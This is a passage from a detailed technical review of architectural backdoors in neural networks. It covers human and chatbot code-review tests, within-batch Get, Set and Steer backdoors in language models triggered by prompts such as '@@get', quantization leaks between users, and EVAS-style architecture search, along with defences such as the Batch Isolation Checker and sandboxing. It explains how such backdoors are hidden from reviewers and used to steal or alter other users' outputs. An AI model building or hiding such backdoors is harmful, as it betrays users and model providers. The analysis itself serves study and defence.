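To test this, Langford and colleagues trained a clean ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, reaching 92.96% accuracy, and copied its weights into networks with three types of backdoor. They deliberately gave the detectors an average error of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. Accuracy stayed between 92.96% and 93.06% in eight of the nine cases, but fell to 90.76% for the shared-path targeted type with an error of 0.1. This type alters the data that later layers receive, so even a weak false alarm interferes with the network's own calculations.

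An attacker can therefore take a respected pretrained model, add a few operations and republish it with its advertised accuracy intact, without any training. The same property lets an attacker insert a backdoor during compilation or into an exported file.

Imperfect detectors also do little harm if they are present from the start of training. In ten-epoch runs, an average detector error of 0.1 reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. The weights differed from those of a clean network trained with the same seed, but a user would need that clean network to notice.

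### What eleven reviewers found

The backdoor adds a median of only 12 lines to a definition of several hundred, so Langford and colleagues tested whether people would spot it. They recruited 11 participants from a university computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate, and five PhD candidates in fields related to machine learning. The participants noticed the backdoor in 37% of reviews. Childress and colleagues later wrote that only 37% of "professional reviewers" noticed it, which mistakes a share of reviews for a share of people and calls a mostly student group professional.

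In the first part of the study, the participants didn't know about backdoors. Each compared five pairs of models, with a minute to read each definition, and said which model in each pair they would rather use. In 36 of the 55 comparisons, one of the two models had a backdoor, and participants chose that model 12 times, or 33%. They mostly based their choices on simplicity, coding style and familiarity. One person rejected a network because it used a common activation function they disliked. The few who mentioned a component belonging to a backdoor quickly dismissed it.

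The 33% is hard to interpret because the two models in a pair always had different architectures. Seven out of ten people chose a clean ResNet over a backdoored AlexNet, but ResNet is also the newer and better network. In a pair where neither model had a backdoor, all ten people who saw it chose the same model, which suggests that preferences between architectures can be strong. Showing participants the same architecture with and without a backdoor would have given a clearer answer.

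For the second part, the researchers explained what architectural backdoors are and gave participants two minutes to look for anything suspicious in a definition. They had written six new backdoors for the study, designed to be hard to find. Participants found the backdoor in 11 of 30 reviews, or 37%. (The paper's text gives "10 out of 55", but the rows of its table add up to 11, and 25 of the 55 reviews were of clean code.) Participants had little confidence in about half of their correct answers. In 10 of the 25 reviews of clean code, they suspected something harmless.

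How often participants found the backdoors varied widely by network. They found them in 8 of 11 reviews of ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2, but in only 3 of 19 reviews of the other four networks.

The backdoor in GoogLeNet reads the network's own output instead of the image, and raises the score of the fourth class when the output suggests features shared by the first three. Bober-Irizar and colleagues had concluded that a detector must read the image directly, but a detector can also use the output, because each position stands for a known class whatever the weights are. A check for connections that carry raw pixels would miss this backdoor, and only one of eight reviewers found it. The printed version is flawed, because a confident prediction for any one of the three classes is enough to trigger it, so ordinary images of those classes would also be classified as the fourth. A simple accuracy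 test would reveal this on a task with ten classes, but the loss would be easy to overlook on a task with a thousand.

The backdoor in Swin Transformer relies on letters that look alike. Several different variables all appear to be named x, though some of their names use Cyrillic or Coptic characters. The code editor displayed these characters slightly differently and warned that they were non-standard. One of six reviewers found the backdoor.

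The participants' most common false alarm was a line that downloads pretrained weights from a Dropbox link. The second most common was a block that rescales images using fixed numbers. Neither was a backdoor, though an attacker could plausibly put one in either place. Langford and colleagues infer that people rely on their general experience with insecure software. Fixed numbers are a poor clue to a backdoor because networks from architecture search contain many of them.

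The researchers write that the study is too small for meaningful statistical inference and that readers should treat the results as anecdotal. They also collected the answers in conversation, which may have influenced what participants said. Even if all 30 reviews had been independent, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 22% to 55%. The study shows that backdoors of this kind can get past people who know some machine learning and have been warned, but it didn't measure how often an experienced security reviewer with a full day would miss them.

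### Language models as code reviewers

On 21 January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave the six backdoored definitions to two free chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, with three prompts. The first asked whether anything in the code was suspicious, and the second asked about backdoors. The third defined architectural backdoors, gave an example and then asked whether the code might contain one. The table counts only clear identifications. The paper puts answers that would have helped an expert but didn't name the backdoor in a separate category.

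| Network | Found by participants | Found by Bard (three prompts) | Found by GPT-3.5 (three prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt | 4 of 6 | 2 | 0 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 4 of 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Swin Transformer | 1 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 of 30 | 8 of 18 | 1 of 18 |

Only Bard outperformed humans at this task, although the abstract makes that claim about language models in general. GPT-3.5 was close to useless. Bard's lead of 44% to 37% amounts to a handful of answers, and the people it was compared with had two minutes each.

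The wording of the prompt mattered at least as much. When the researchers asked Bard an open question about two clean models, it listed nine harmless components as suspicious. When they asked directly for a backdoor, it flagged nothing in those two models and still found three of the six real backdoors. Bard did worst with the prompt that included the definition and the example, finding two backdoors and twice refusing to answer.

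Both chatbots are now several generations out of date, so these scores are a poor guide to what a current model would find. The test design is still useful because it includes clean code, so it can distinguish a reviewer that recognizes backdoors from a useless one that flags every definition.

### The proposed defences

The detector needs data that the attacker can interpret without knowing the weights. In a typical network, only the raw input, the final output and the outputs of any frozen pretrained layers can be interpreted this way. Langford and colleagues' most useful idea for a defender is to follow the data from those places to the nearest trainable layers, check that nothing unexpected happens on the way, and ignore the rest of the network's definition. That is far less work than reading all of it, and it covers the GoogLeNet backdoor as well as those that read the image.

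Drawing the graph can help too, especially with separate and interleaved paths, but the viewer torchviz shows only components with learned parameters, so it leaves out most of an architectural backdoor. Langford and colleagues recommend looking at the compiled graph after all optimisations have run. They admit that large networks are hard to judge this way, and give the example of YOLOv5, a popular object detector whose graph has a harmless part that looks very much like a backdoor.

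Banning particular gates would achieve little because there are so many alternatives. A random search over standard operations produced 1,067 exact NAND gates and 7,709 near-perfect ones using just four operations each, and the number grows exponentially with the number of operations. One of the near-perfect gates, $\cos(\tan(\min(a, \sinh b)))$, is hard to recognize as logic, but it outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1, in which case it outputs 0.013.

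The researchers suggest a broader rule that rejects any long chain of operations without weights unless it is on a list of accepted exceptions, such as the Mish activation function. This should catch most gate-based detectors but would also raise some false alarms. They would also ban hypernetworks, which generate the weights of other networks, because they make a backdoor much harder to locate. Finally, they argue that users should be able to verify where every part of a model came from.

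Their other proposal, architectural sandboxing, is meant to disable a backdoor without finding it. The user adds a small trainable layer before the network and another after it. The first layer is a convolution that mixes the colour channels within each pixel. Once trained, it passes on the information the network needs but changes the pixel values, so what reaches the detector no longer matches the trigger. The second layer mixes the class scores, so the attacker can no longer be sure which class each of the original network's outputs stands for.

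There is little evidence that sandboxing works. Langford and colleagues report in one place that it disrupts their backdoors while preserving accuracy, and in another that it slightly lowers accuracy and only partly disables them. They give no figures for either claim. Sandboxing also leaves the backdoor in the network, where some unknown input could still trigger it. And because the user has to train the new layers, it doesn't help someone who runs a finished model without training it.

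If the detector fires and sets the output to zeros, the back layer outputs only its biases, which are the same for every image, so the prediction is still worthless. Protection against this attack therefore depends entirely on the front layer. But if the detector needs an exact match, a change as small as the fading in the earlier example would stop it from firing.

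## A graph that leaks data between users served together

In the attacks described so far, the trigger changes the model's answer to the input that contains it. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler and colleagues use a trigger in one user's request to steal or change the answer to another user's request. The attack is possible because servers usually run a model on several users' inputs at once.

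Processing one request at a time would leave much of a graphics processor idle. A server therefore collects requests from several users, stacks them as the rows of one array, called a batch, and runs the whole batch through the model together. It then splits the output and returns each row to the right user. The rows should not affect each other. A linear layer followed by ReLU, for example, computes row $i$ of its output only from row $i$ of its input:

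$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W x_i + b)$$

Every row uses the same weights, but user 2's input $x_2$ does not appear in the formula for user 1's output $y_1$. Nothing enforces this separation, though. Standard operations can read and write any row of an array, and a graph may contain them anywhere.

### Get, Set and Steer

The paper describes three attacks. Suppose the attacker's request is in the first row of a batch of two, the victim's is in the second, and the attacker's prompt contains the trigger.

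| Attack | What the attacker receives | What the victim receives |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answer to the attacker's prompt | Answer to the victim's prompt |
| Get | Answer to the victim's prompt | Answer to the victim's prompt |
| Set | Answer to the attacker's prompt | Answer to the attacker's prompt |
| Steer | Answer to the attacker's prompt | An answer pushed in a direction the attacker chose |

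The researchers built these attacks into language models, which write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To avoid reprocessing the earlier text at every step, the model caches some numbers, including a set called keys, for each token so far. The trigger detector adds the first layer's keys for the first two tokens of the attacker's prompt and checks whether the sum is within 0.01 of a stored constant. One published trigger is a prompt starting with "@@get". The keys stay in the cache, so the backdoor remains active until the answer is complete.

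In a Get attack, the detector outputs 1 when the trigger is present, and the graph copies the victim's row of the model's final scores into the attacker's row. Otherwise the detector outputs 0, and the graph copies the attacker's row onto itself, which changes nothing. A Set attack overwrites the victim's scores with the attacker's. A Steer attack multiplies the detector's output by a stored vector and adds the result to the model's internal values for the victim. The signal in these attacks crosses between rows, whereas the separate, shared and interleaved paths of earlier designs stay within the computation for one input.

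Küchler and colleagues describe Get and Set as certain to work once the trigger is active, because they simply move data. They move the scores for the next token, so if the server picks tokens at random in proportion to those scores, the attacker's copy may not match the victim's text word for word.

Neither attack reveals the victim's prompt. To obtain it, the attacker can steer the model into repeating the prompt at the start of the victim's answer, but would also need a Get-style copy to read that answer.

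### What the attacker needs

The attacker, who could be someone in the supply chain, an insider or the hosting company, has to change the graph before deployment. The attacker must also be able to send requests to the deployed model and get one into the same batch as a victim's. The researchers edited models in the ONNX format. The paper assumes that the server software and the compiler work correctly, and that a user's position in the batch either doesn't depend on the input or is random. The published detector reads only the first row of the batch, so a trigger in another row does nothing and the attacker has to try again.

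Get and Set together add 19 operations to Gemma-2B, a small Google language model whose graph has more than 4,000. The 5.7 GB file grows by 8 KB. The altered model would almost certainly still pass an ordinary accuracy test.

Unlike the detectors of Bober-Irizar and colleagues or Langford and colleagues, this one depends on the model's learned weights. The weights determine the keys, and the attacker calculates the stored constant for one particular set of weights. Retraining from scratch would almost certainly disable the published trigger, and fine-tuning that changes the first layer might too. Neither happens in the case the paper considers, where the victim's provider downloads a finished model and serves it unchanged. The detector checks only the sum of the keys, so any other pair of opening tokens whose keys add up to the same value would also activate the backdoor.

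### How well steering works

Steering is less reliable than copying. It builds on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that adding one fixed vector to a language model's internal values can make it refuse harmless requests. Küchler and colleagues paired each of 100 random web texts with the reply they wanted, then fine-tuned one or two layers of the chat model Gemma-2B-IT with the rest frozen. When the backdoor detects the trigger, it applies the resulting change in the weights. The table shows how often the model gave the desired reply when they changed a single layer, with layers numbered from 0.

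| Desired reply | Unmodified model | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the prompt after "Your question is" | 8% | 51% | 10% | 88% |
| Asks for context and repeats the prompt | 8% | 59% | 74% | 92% |
| Refuses, using the word "sorry" | 0% | 21% | 9% | 67% |
| Threatens to report the user to a security team | 2% | 12% | 99% | 12% |

The best layer to change depends on the intended reply, with no obvious pattern. Changing layers 1 and 2 together raised refusals to 100%, while changing layers 6 and 7 produced the "Your question is" reply in only 7% of cases, no better than the unmodified model. An attacker can test every layer in advance and keep the best one, so the high figures are the relevant ones for a defender. The scoring only checked for certain words, and some replies it counted as successful were odd. When a user mentioned a stomach ache, one steered model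 accused them of inappropriate language and repeatedly threatened to report them. The paper's 2026 revision also reports steering tests on Qwen2-VL-2B, which accepts images as well as text, and the larger Apertus-8B.

### Checking that the rows stay separate

The Batch Isolation Checker, a defence by Küchler and colleagues, analyses the graph before deployment. It is designed to prove non-interference, meaning that no user's output depends on another user's input.

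The checker labels each input value in the batch with its user's number and gives the weights a neutral label. It then goes through the graph one operation at a time and works out whose data could have influenced each value. At the end, every value in user 1's output should carry only user 1's label.

Storing a full list of users for every value would take too much memory in a large batch. The checker stores only the lowest and highest user number, which is enough to distinguish one user from several. When an operation combines two values, it combines their labels as follows:

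$$(a_{\min}, a_{\max}) \star (b_{\min}, b_{\max}) = \big(\min(a_{\min}, b_{\min}),\ \max(a_{\max}, b_{\max})\big)$$

The neutral label is $(+\infty, -\infty)$, which leaves any label it meets unchanged.

| Operation | Labels before | Label after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply ReLU to user 1's value | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | User 1 only |
| Multiply user 1's value by a weight | (1, 1) and (+∞, −∞) | (1, 1) | User 1 only |
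| Add user 3's value to user 1's | (1, 1) and (3, 3) | (1, 3) | Mixed |
| Add user 2's value to that sum | (1, 3) and (2, 2) | (1, 3) | Mixed |

The last label no longer shows that user 2 is involved, but the checker only has to detect that the value is mixed. A mixed value stays mixed because further operations can only lower the minimum or raise the maximum.

Operations that move data need their own rules. If a fixed number selects the row to copy, the checker can follow which user's data goes where. If the number is random or depends on someone's input, the checker has to allow for every row the operation might select. It catches a Get attack this way because the attacker's prompt determines which row the graph copies. The attacker's output could therefore contain either user's data, so the checker labels it (1, 2) instead of (1, 1). The checker doesn't need to know the trigger or run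 the model on it.

Passing the check proves that a model's graph leaks nothing between rows at the input sizes checked. An attacker could build a backdoor that works only at another batch size or prompt length, so Küchler and colleagues say that a provider must check every variant it deploys. The proof doesn't cover timing, data that the server stores outside the graph, or changes that a compiler makes afterwards. It also doesn't rule out other architectural backdoors. For example, a backdoor that detects a checkerboard in a user's picture and spoils that user's result would pass, because no data crosses between rows.

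The check can also reject graphs that leak nothing. For example, if a graph subtracts user 2's value from itself and adds the resulting zero to user 1's value, user 1's result is unchanged, but its label becomes (1, 2) and the model fails the check. The paper gives no false-positive rate, so it is unclear how often real models would be wrongly rejected.

Even the largest models took less than 30 minutes to check on a server with 32 virtual processors and no graphics card, and a provider needs to run the check only once for each configuration. The checker requires both an ONNX graph whose array sizes don't depend on users' data, and a rule for every operation in the graph.

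### What a scan of public models found

The researchers ran the checker on models from the ONNX Community, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They selected 519 repositories with permissive licences, containing 1,680 model files and about a terabyte of data.

The checker proved 361 files safe and found leakage in 269. The other 1,050, more than 60% of the total, got neither result. To get a result, a file had to pass a validity check, have fixed array sizes, use batching in a way the researchers could identify, and contain only operations the checker supported. The files with leakage make up 16% of all the files and 43% of those with a result, but neither percentage is a good estimate for public models in general.

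Childress and colleagues give the same figure, 269 "real-world ONNX models", but it counts files, and one repository can hold several versions of the same model. They discuss the result under compiler-based backdoors, although Küchler and colleagues describe the leakage as unintended and don't attribute it to a compromised compiler.

The source of the leakage was ONNX's *DynamicQuantizeLinear*, a standard operator that converts numbers to 8 bits to save memory and time. It represents each number as a whole number of equal steps, with 256 levels available. "Dynamic" means that it calculates the step size from the data while the model runs:

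$$\text{step} = \frac{\max(0, \max x) - \min(0, \min x)}{255}$$

Here $x$ is the array of every user's rows, so one user's largest value can change the rounding of everyone else's data. Suppose user 1's values are 0.1, 0.6 and 1, and none of user 2's values are negative. If user 2's largest value is 0.9, the step is 1/255, or about 0.004. If user 2's largest value is 100, the step is 100/255, or about 0.39.

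| User 1's value | After rounding, if user 2's largest value is 0.9 | After rounding, if user 2's largest value is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.18 |

User 1 sends the same input to the same model in both cases, but the later layers receive different numbers. These differences can reach user 1's output and carry some information about user 2's data.

### From a leak to an attack

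Küchler and colleagues thought this leakage might be difficult to exploit. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, then used dynamic quantization to recover another user's text without changing the model's graph.

The attacker shares a batch with the victim and records the probability that the model gives to the top token in the attacker's own output. The attacker then runs a copy of the model and tries candidate tokens in the victim's place, one at a time, looking for one that reproduces the recorded probability almost exactly. When the attacker tried the most likely continuations first, the attack needed an average of about 1,000 to 1,300 guesses per token on two general-purpose models, compared with about 25,000 for a random search.

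In attempts that finished within four hours, the attack recovered at least 99.6% of tokens on three small language models, the largest with 135 million parameters. With Wikipedia text, 96 and 88 out of 100 attempts finished on the two general-purpose models, but only 12 did on the third, which was trained solely on children's stories. The attack also identified which of 10,000 handwritten digits a victim had submitted to an image classifier. When the researchers removed the victim's image from the candidates, the attack guessed the digit barely better than chance.

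These were laboratory tests with two users per batch. Foerster and colleagues suggest that an attacker facing a larger batch could fill all the other places with identical requests. Noise is a more serious obstacle, because the attack looks for matches to within one millionth. When the researchers sent the same prompt to a commercial service 20 times, with the setting that should remove randomness, the probabilities varied from run to run. They didn't demonstrate the attack on a live service, and nobody has shown that any of the 269 files can be exploited this way.

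### Permitting leakage and building it in

A graph with a batch-wide quantization step can leak one user's data to another, but it doesn't contain a backdoor in Langford and colleagues' sense, since it has no trigger and no hidden function. The leak is always present, and an attacker has to work out the victim's data from small changes in rounding. A Get backdoor stays inactive until someone sends the trigger, then delivers the model's answer to the victim directly to the attacker.

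Some mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens to different sub-networks, also leak data between users by accident. Hayes and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can change the output of other users in the batch by overfilling a sub-network's queue. That year, Yona and colleagues stole a victim's prompt by exploiting how such a model breaks ties.

The checker cannot distinguish accidental leaks from deliberate ones, because both break non-interference. A reviewer has to tell them apart by looking at the operations involved. A standard quantization operator has an obvious innocent purpose, unlike an operation that copies one user's final scores into another user's row depending on how a prompt begins.

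A provider that finds a Get backdoor should discard the file, but it can fix the leak from dynamic quantization by using a separate step size for each token. According to Foerster and colleagues, this removes the leak entirely, is often more accurate, and can be faster on modern graphics processors. Software built to serve language models already usually does this for 8-bit integers. But they found that vLLM, a widely used server for such models, still defaulted to one step size for the whole batch in one of its 8-bit floating-point modes, as did the dynamic quantization tools in ONNX Runtime and PyTorch.

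## Architecture search steered towards exploitable networks

In the attacks described so far, a person designed the backdoor and placed it in the graph. Architecture search might automate this. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried it in 2022 with little success. Later that year, another group searched for networks that are unusually easy to fool, though it is doubtful whether the networks they found contain a backdoor.

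An architecture search has a search space, which is the set of structures it can build, a scoring rule that ranks them, and a search method that picks which ones to try. Many searches design only a small cell and stack copies of it to make the full network. A cell has a few nodes joined by connections, and each connection applies one operation from a short list, such as a convolution, a pooling step or a skip connection. (In these diagrams the operations sit on the connections, whereas in a computational graph they are the nodes.)

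DARTS, a widely used search method, avoids testing cells one by one. As Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, it applies every operation on the list to each connection at once and takes a weighted average of the results:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\, o(x)$$

Here $\alpha_o$ is an adjustable number for operation $o$. If a connection has three possible operations with $\alpha$ values of 1, 0 and 0, their shares are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. DARTS trains the network's ordinary weights on one set of images and adjusts the $\alpha$ values to reduce the error on a separate validation set. At the end, it keeps only the operation with the largest share on each connection.

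### A backdoor term in DARTS

Bober-Irizar and colleagues changed the scoring rule. Their version of DARTS measured the error on clean validation images, $L_{\mathrm{val}}$, and on the same images with the trigger added, $L_{\mathrm{trig}}$. It then adjusted the $\alpha$ values to make this difference as low as possible:

$$L_{\mathrm{backdoor}} = L_{\mathrm{val}} - L_{\mathrm{trig}}$$

The difference is zero if the trigger has no effect and negative if the trigger makes the model worse. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which contradicts its description. The weights learned only the ordinary task, so any backdoor had to come from the structure. An earlier version maximised only the error on triggered images and produced networks that did badly on all images.

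On handwritten digits, the backdoor loss fell below zero, but only to about −0.03 in the published plot. A gap of 0.03 in this measure of error means the trigger lowers the probability of the correct class by about 3% on average, for example from 0.90 to 0.87, so the model nearly always picks the same class as before. Fine-tuning then removed the backdoors within a few epochs, except those whose triggers lay outside the range of real images, such as negative pixel values in a model that expects positive ones. A simple range check on inputs would block those triggers.

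Bober-Irizar and colleagues blame the search space, believing that a backdoor needs more complex connections than DARTS can build. This is plausible, since their checkerboard detector uses exponentials and multiplies two signals, and a typical DARTS list of operations includes neither. In the preprint, they add that small triggers are more likely to fire by accident during training, which trains the weights to cancel the backdoor. The exceptions fit this explanation, because a trigger that can't occur in the training data never fires during training. They still expect that searches over richer spaces, such as randomly wired networks, could make the attack practical and very hard to spot by eye.

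### A separate trigger for each image

In *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2022) describe EVAS ("exploitable and vulnerable arch search"), a method that searches for architectures against which an attack is easy to train, rather than for a structure that recognises a fixed pattern. They presented a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023 under the title *The Dark Side of AutoML*.

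The attacker runs the search privately and publishes the resulting architecture, which the user then trains on clean data. Pang and colleagues consider this realistic because searches take a lot of computation, so many people use architectures that others have found. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with anyone's search software, and has about as much access as someone who publishes a model definition.

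The triggers come from a generator, a small neural network that takes an image and produces a trigger for that image alone. Each trigger consists of a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which combine with the image $x$ pixel by pixel:

$$\tilde{x} = x(1 - m) + p\,m$$

Where the mask is 0, the image stays as it was, and where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces it. Values in between blend the two, so a pixel of 0.8 with a pattern value of 0 and a mask value of 0.25 becomes 0.6.

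The attacker first trains a copy of the architecture on clean data for the same task, then trains the generator to alter images so that this copy assigns them to the target class. To attack the victim's model, the attacker passes images through the generator and submits the altered images. This method suits digital images, but a printed sticker could not carry a different trigger for each view of a scene.

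Pang and colleagues chose input-specific triggers partly because defences can detect a universal trigger more easily. They also mistakenly write that building a universal trigger into an architecture requires poisoned training data. Bober-Irizar and colleagues' checkerboard backdoor works in models trained on clean data.

### Scoring an architecture without training it

Pang and colleagues call an architecture exploitable if some generator can bring the following loss below a chosen threshold:

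$$L_{\mathrm{atk}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\ell(f(g(x)), t)\big]$$

The first term is the trained classifier $f$'s error on clean images with correct labels $y$. The second is its error on the generator's altered images $g(x)$ with the target class $t$ as the label, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Calculating this loss directly would require training a classifier and a generator for every architecture in the search. EVAS instead estimates, before any training, how easy the generator would be to train.

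The estimate uses the neural tangent kernel, which is calculated from a table with a row for each network output and a column for each weight. Each entry measures how much a small change in that weight changes that output. Multiplying the table by its transpose gives the kernel, a matrix with one row and one column per output. The kernel's eigenvalues measure how quickly training can move the outputs in different directions.

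The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. If it is near 1, training can move the outputs about equally easily in every direction, but if it is high, training is very slow in some directions.

EVAS calculates the kernel for the generator's weights $\vartheta$, with the generator's altered images feeding into the classifier:

$$\hat{\Theta}(\vartheta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\theta}\big[J J^{\top}\big], \qquad J = \frac{\partial f(g(x;\vartheta);\theta)}{\partial \vartheta}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

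$J$ is the table of changes, and $\kappa$ is the condition number. The average is over many images $x$ and many random settings of the classifier's weights $\theta$, because the attacker doesn't know which weights the user's training will produce.

Suppose the generator has only two weights and the classifier two outputs. If the first weight moves only the first output, at a rate of 3, and the second moves only the second output, at a rate of 1, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, so $\kappa$ is 9. If both rates are 2, both eigenvalues are 4 and $\kappa$ is 1, so EVAS would prefer the second architecture. (The paper defines the outputs as probabilities. Those always add up to 1, which would make the smallest eigenvalue zero and $\kappa$ infinite, so the actual calculation presumably uses raw scores or some other variant.)

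The researchers tested the score on 900 random architectures by training a classifier and then a generator for each. They report that architectures with a lower $\kappa$ strongly tended to have a higher attack success rate, but give no correlation coefficient for this relationship. The score had little relation to clean accuracy, which was between 80% and 95% for most architectures.

### Searching 15,625 architectures

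The search space comes from NATS-Bench, a standard benchmark for comparing search methods. Its cell has four nodes and six connections. Each connection can have a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection or nothing, so there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible cells.

EVAS uses a genetic search that starts with a pool of 50 random architectures and calculates $\kappa$ for each. In every round, it draws ten from the pool, takes the one with the lowest $\kappa$, and makes a copy with one operation swapped at random. The copy replaces the oldest architecture in the pool. After 4,000 rounds, the search has scored at most 4,050 architectures, about a quarter of the space. Scoring the whole space would take only about four times as much work, so the attack depends much more on the score than on the search method.

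The paper also gives results for 25 architectures that differ from each other in at most two connections. The one EVAS chose has the lowest $\kappa$, 3.48, and the highest attack success rate, 81.5%. But the architecture with the next lowest $\kappa$, 3.68, has a success rate of only 46.8%. Success averages 53% for the twelve architectures with $\kappa$ below 10 and 41% for the other thirteen. $\kappa$ is therefore a rough guide, and an attacker would still want to train and test a few of the best candidates.

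### Attack success rates

Pang and colleagues used the same EVAS architecture, found on CIFAR-10, in all their main tests. They compared it with ResNet18 and two random architectures from the search space. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet16 contains 16×16-pixel photographs in 120 classes. The table shows how often the networks assigned the altered images to the target class.

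| Dataset | Victim's model | EVAS | ResNet18 | Random I | Random II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Attacker's trained model | 81.5% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same model, fine-tuned | 74.4% | 53.9% | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained from scratch | 64.6% | 31.2% | 39.7% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Attacker's trained model | 61.0% | 53.5% | 42.4% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Same model, fine-tuned | 53.5% | 50.4% | 38.9% | 25.4% |
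| CIFAR-100 | Retrained from scratch | 49.5% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 39.2% |
| ImageNet16 | Attacker's trained model | 55.8% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 32.2% |

The attack is strongest in the rows for the attacker's trained model, because the generator trained against the same weights it attacks. These rows apply to a victim who uses the attacker's finished model. The rows for retraining from scratch apply to a victim who takes only the architecture and so ends up with different weights. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate on the retrained EVAS network is still more than twice that on ResNet18.

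Pang and colleagues attribute this partly to architecture-level backdoors being less sensitive to retraining, but their figures don't consistently support that. On CIFAR-10, Random II loses only two points, while the EVAS network loses 17. On CIFAR-100, the EVAS network loses 11.5 points, more than any other network, and its lead over ResNet18 shrinks to five. The tables give no error ranges, so it is hard to tell how meaningful a difference of that size is.

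The EVAS network is also less accurate than ResNet18 on clean images, with 94.3% against 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and 71.5% against 78.1% on CIFAR-100. It is more accurate than both random architectures, but a user choosing an image classifier by published accuracy would probably pick ResNet18.

### Results against the standard defences

Neural Cleanse flags a class if its anomaly score is above 2, but the target classes of the EVAS models scored between 0.62 and 0.90 on the three datasets. STRIP scored between 0.49 and 0.51 at separating altered images from clean ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

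The architecture contributes little to these results. In the 2023 version, Pang and colleagues also trained generators against ResNet18 and the two random architectures on CIFAR-10, and both defences failed on those models too. They conclude that the evasion comes mainly from the input-specific triggers. Both defences rely on a trigger having the same effect on many images, but each of these triggers works on only one. Neural Cleanse also has no backdoor to find in the weights, because the models were trained normally on clean data.

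The results for fine-pruning are mixed.

| Dataset | EVAS before | EVAS after | ResNet18 before | ResNet18 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.5% | 72.6% | 59.7% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.0% | 54.6% | 53.5% | 38.5% |
| ImageNet16 | 55.8% | 32.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |

The EVAS network loses less than ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, about the same amount on CIFAR-10, and more on ImageNet16, where it loses 23 points and ResNet18 loses 15. The paper describes the effect on EVAS as limited and even smaller than on ResNet18, but this is true only of CIFAR-100.

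### A backdoor or an ordinary weakness?

Although nobody had put a backdoor in ResNet18, the same procedure fooled it almost 60% of the time, and it fooled the two random architectures about half the time. The EVAS network is more vulnerable than these three, but the difference is one of degree. Langford and colleagues' backdoors, by contrast, took effect on every triggered image because the graph contained a detector for the trigger.

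Under Wang and colleagues' definitions, the attack also resembles an adversarial example more than a backdoor, because the generator makes a new alteration for each image and the victim's model is built from standard operations and trained without tampering. The attacker has no secret trigger either, since anyone with the architecture and suitable data could train their own generator.

The size of the alterations also matters, because a large enough change can turn a picture of a bird into something that any good classifier would call an aeroplane. The attack loss above has no term to keep the change small, and the results tables don't report how much of each image the generator altered.

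Pang and colleagues hypothesise that certain combinations of 1×1 and 3×3 convolutions create architecture-level "shortcuts" that recognise the trigger patterns, but they leave the causes to future work. Their best evidence comes from testing all 32 combinations of the two sizes on the five connections in the EVAS cell that have convolutions. The median attack success rate was 58%, slightly below ResNet18's, and only two combinations exceeded 70%. The most vulnerable reached 87.1%, and changing any one of its five convolutions to the other size reduced that to between 48% and 60%.

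Such a sharp drop suggests that the exact combination matters, which fits the shortcut hypothesis, but it could also partly reflect chance variation between training runs. The original EVAS architecture must be among the 32, yet none of them has its success rate of 81.5%. The most likely match is the most vulnerable one, which has the same clean accuracy. If so, two measurements of the same architecture differ by more than five points. Repeating each measurement several times would show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

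Heatmaps of the pixels that influenced the model's decisions give the hypothesis little support. For two altered images that the EVAS model assigned to the same target class, the heatmaps highlighted different features. On clean images, the researchers found no significant difference between the EVAS network's heatmaps and those of the less vulnerable random architectures.

EVAS ranks architectures by condition number alone. The convolutions and skip connection in the cell it found process every image, clean or altered, so no part of the cell is dormant. In their survey, Childress and colleagues instead describe EVAS as an attack that adds a malicious reward term to the search, which then selects architectures with a dormant "shortcut" subgraph. A malicious reward term is a better description of the DARTS experiment, which barely worked as an attack.

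No independent replication of EVAS appears to have been published by October 2026, and the survey's discussion of attacks through architecture search relies on Pang and colleagues' work. The original evidence comes from one published architecture, one small search space and low-resolution images. Pang and colleagues found that adding a tiny amount of poisoned data made the attack far more reliable, but adding it requires access to the user's training data.

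To detect this weakness, a defender would have to measure how easily the architecture can be fooled. Comparing graphs wouldn't reveal the weakness, because the user receives exactly the architecture that the attacker advertised, and neither would searching for trigger detectors or unusual operations. The defender could either train a generator against the architecture or calculate $\kappa$ and compare it with the values for similar architectures. Calculating $\kappa$ takes less computation, but among the 25 related architectures, a low $\kappa$ often went with an unremarkable success rate.

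### Are searched networks weaker in general?

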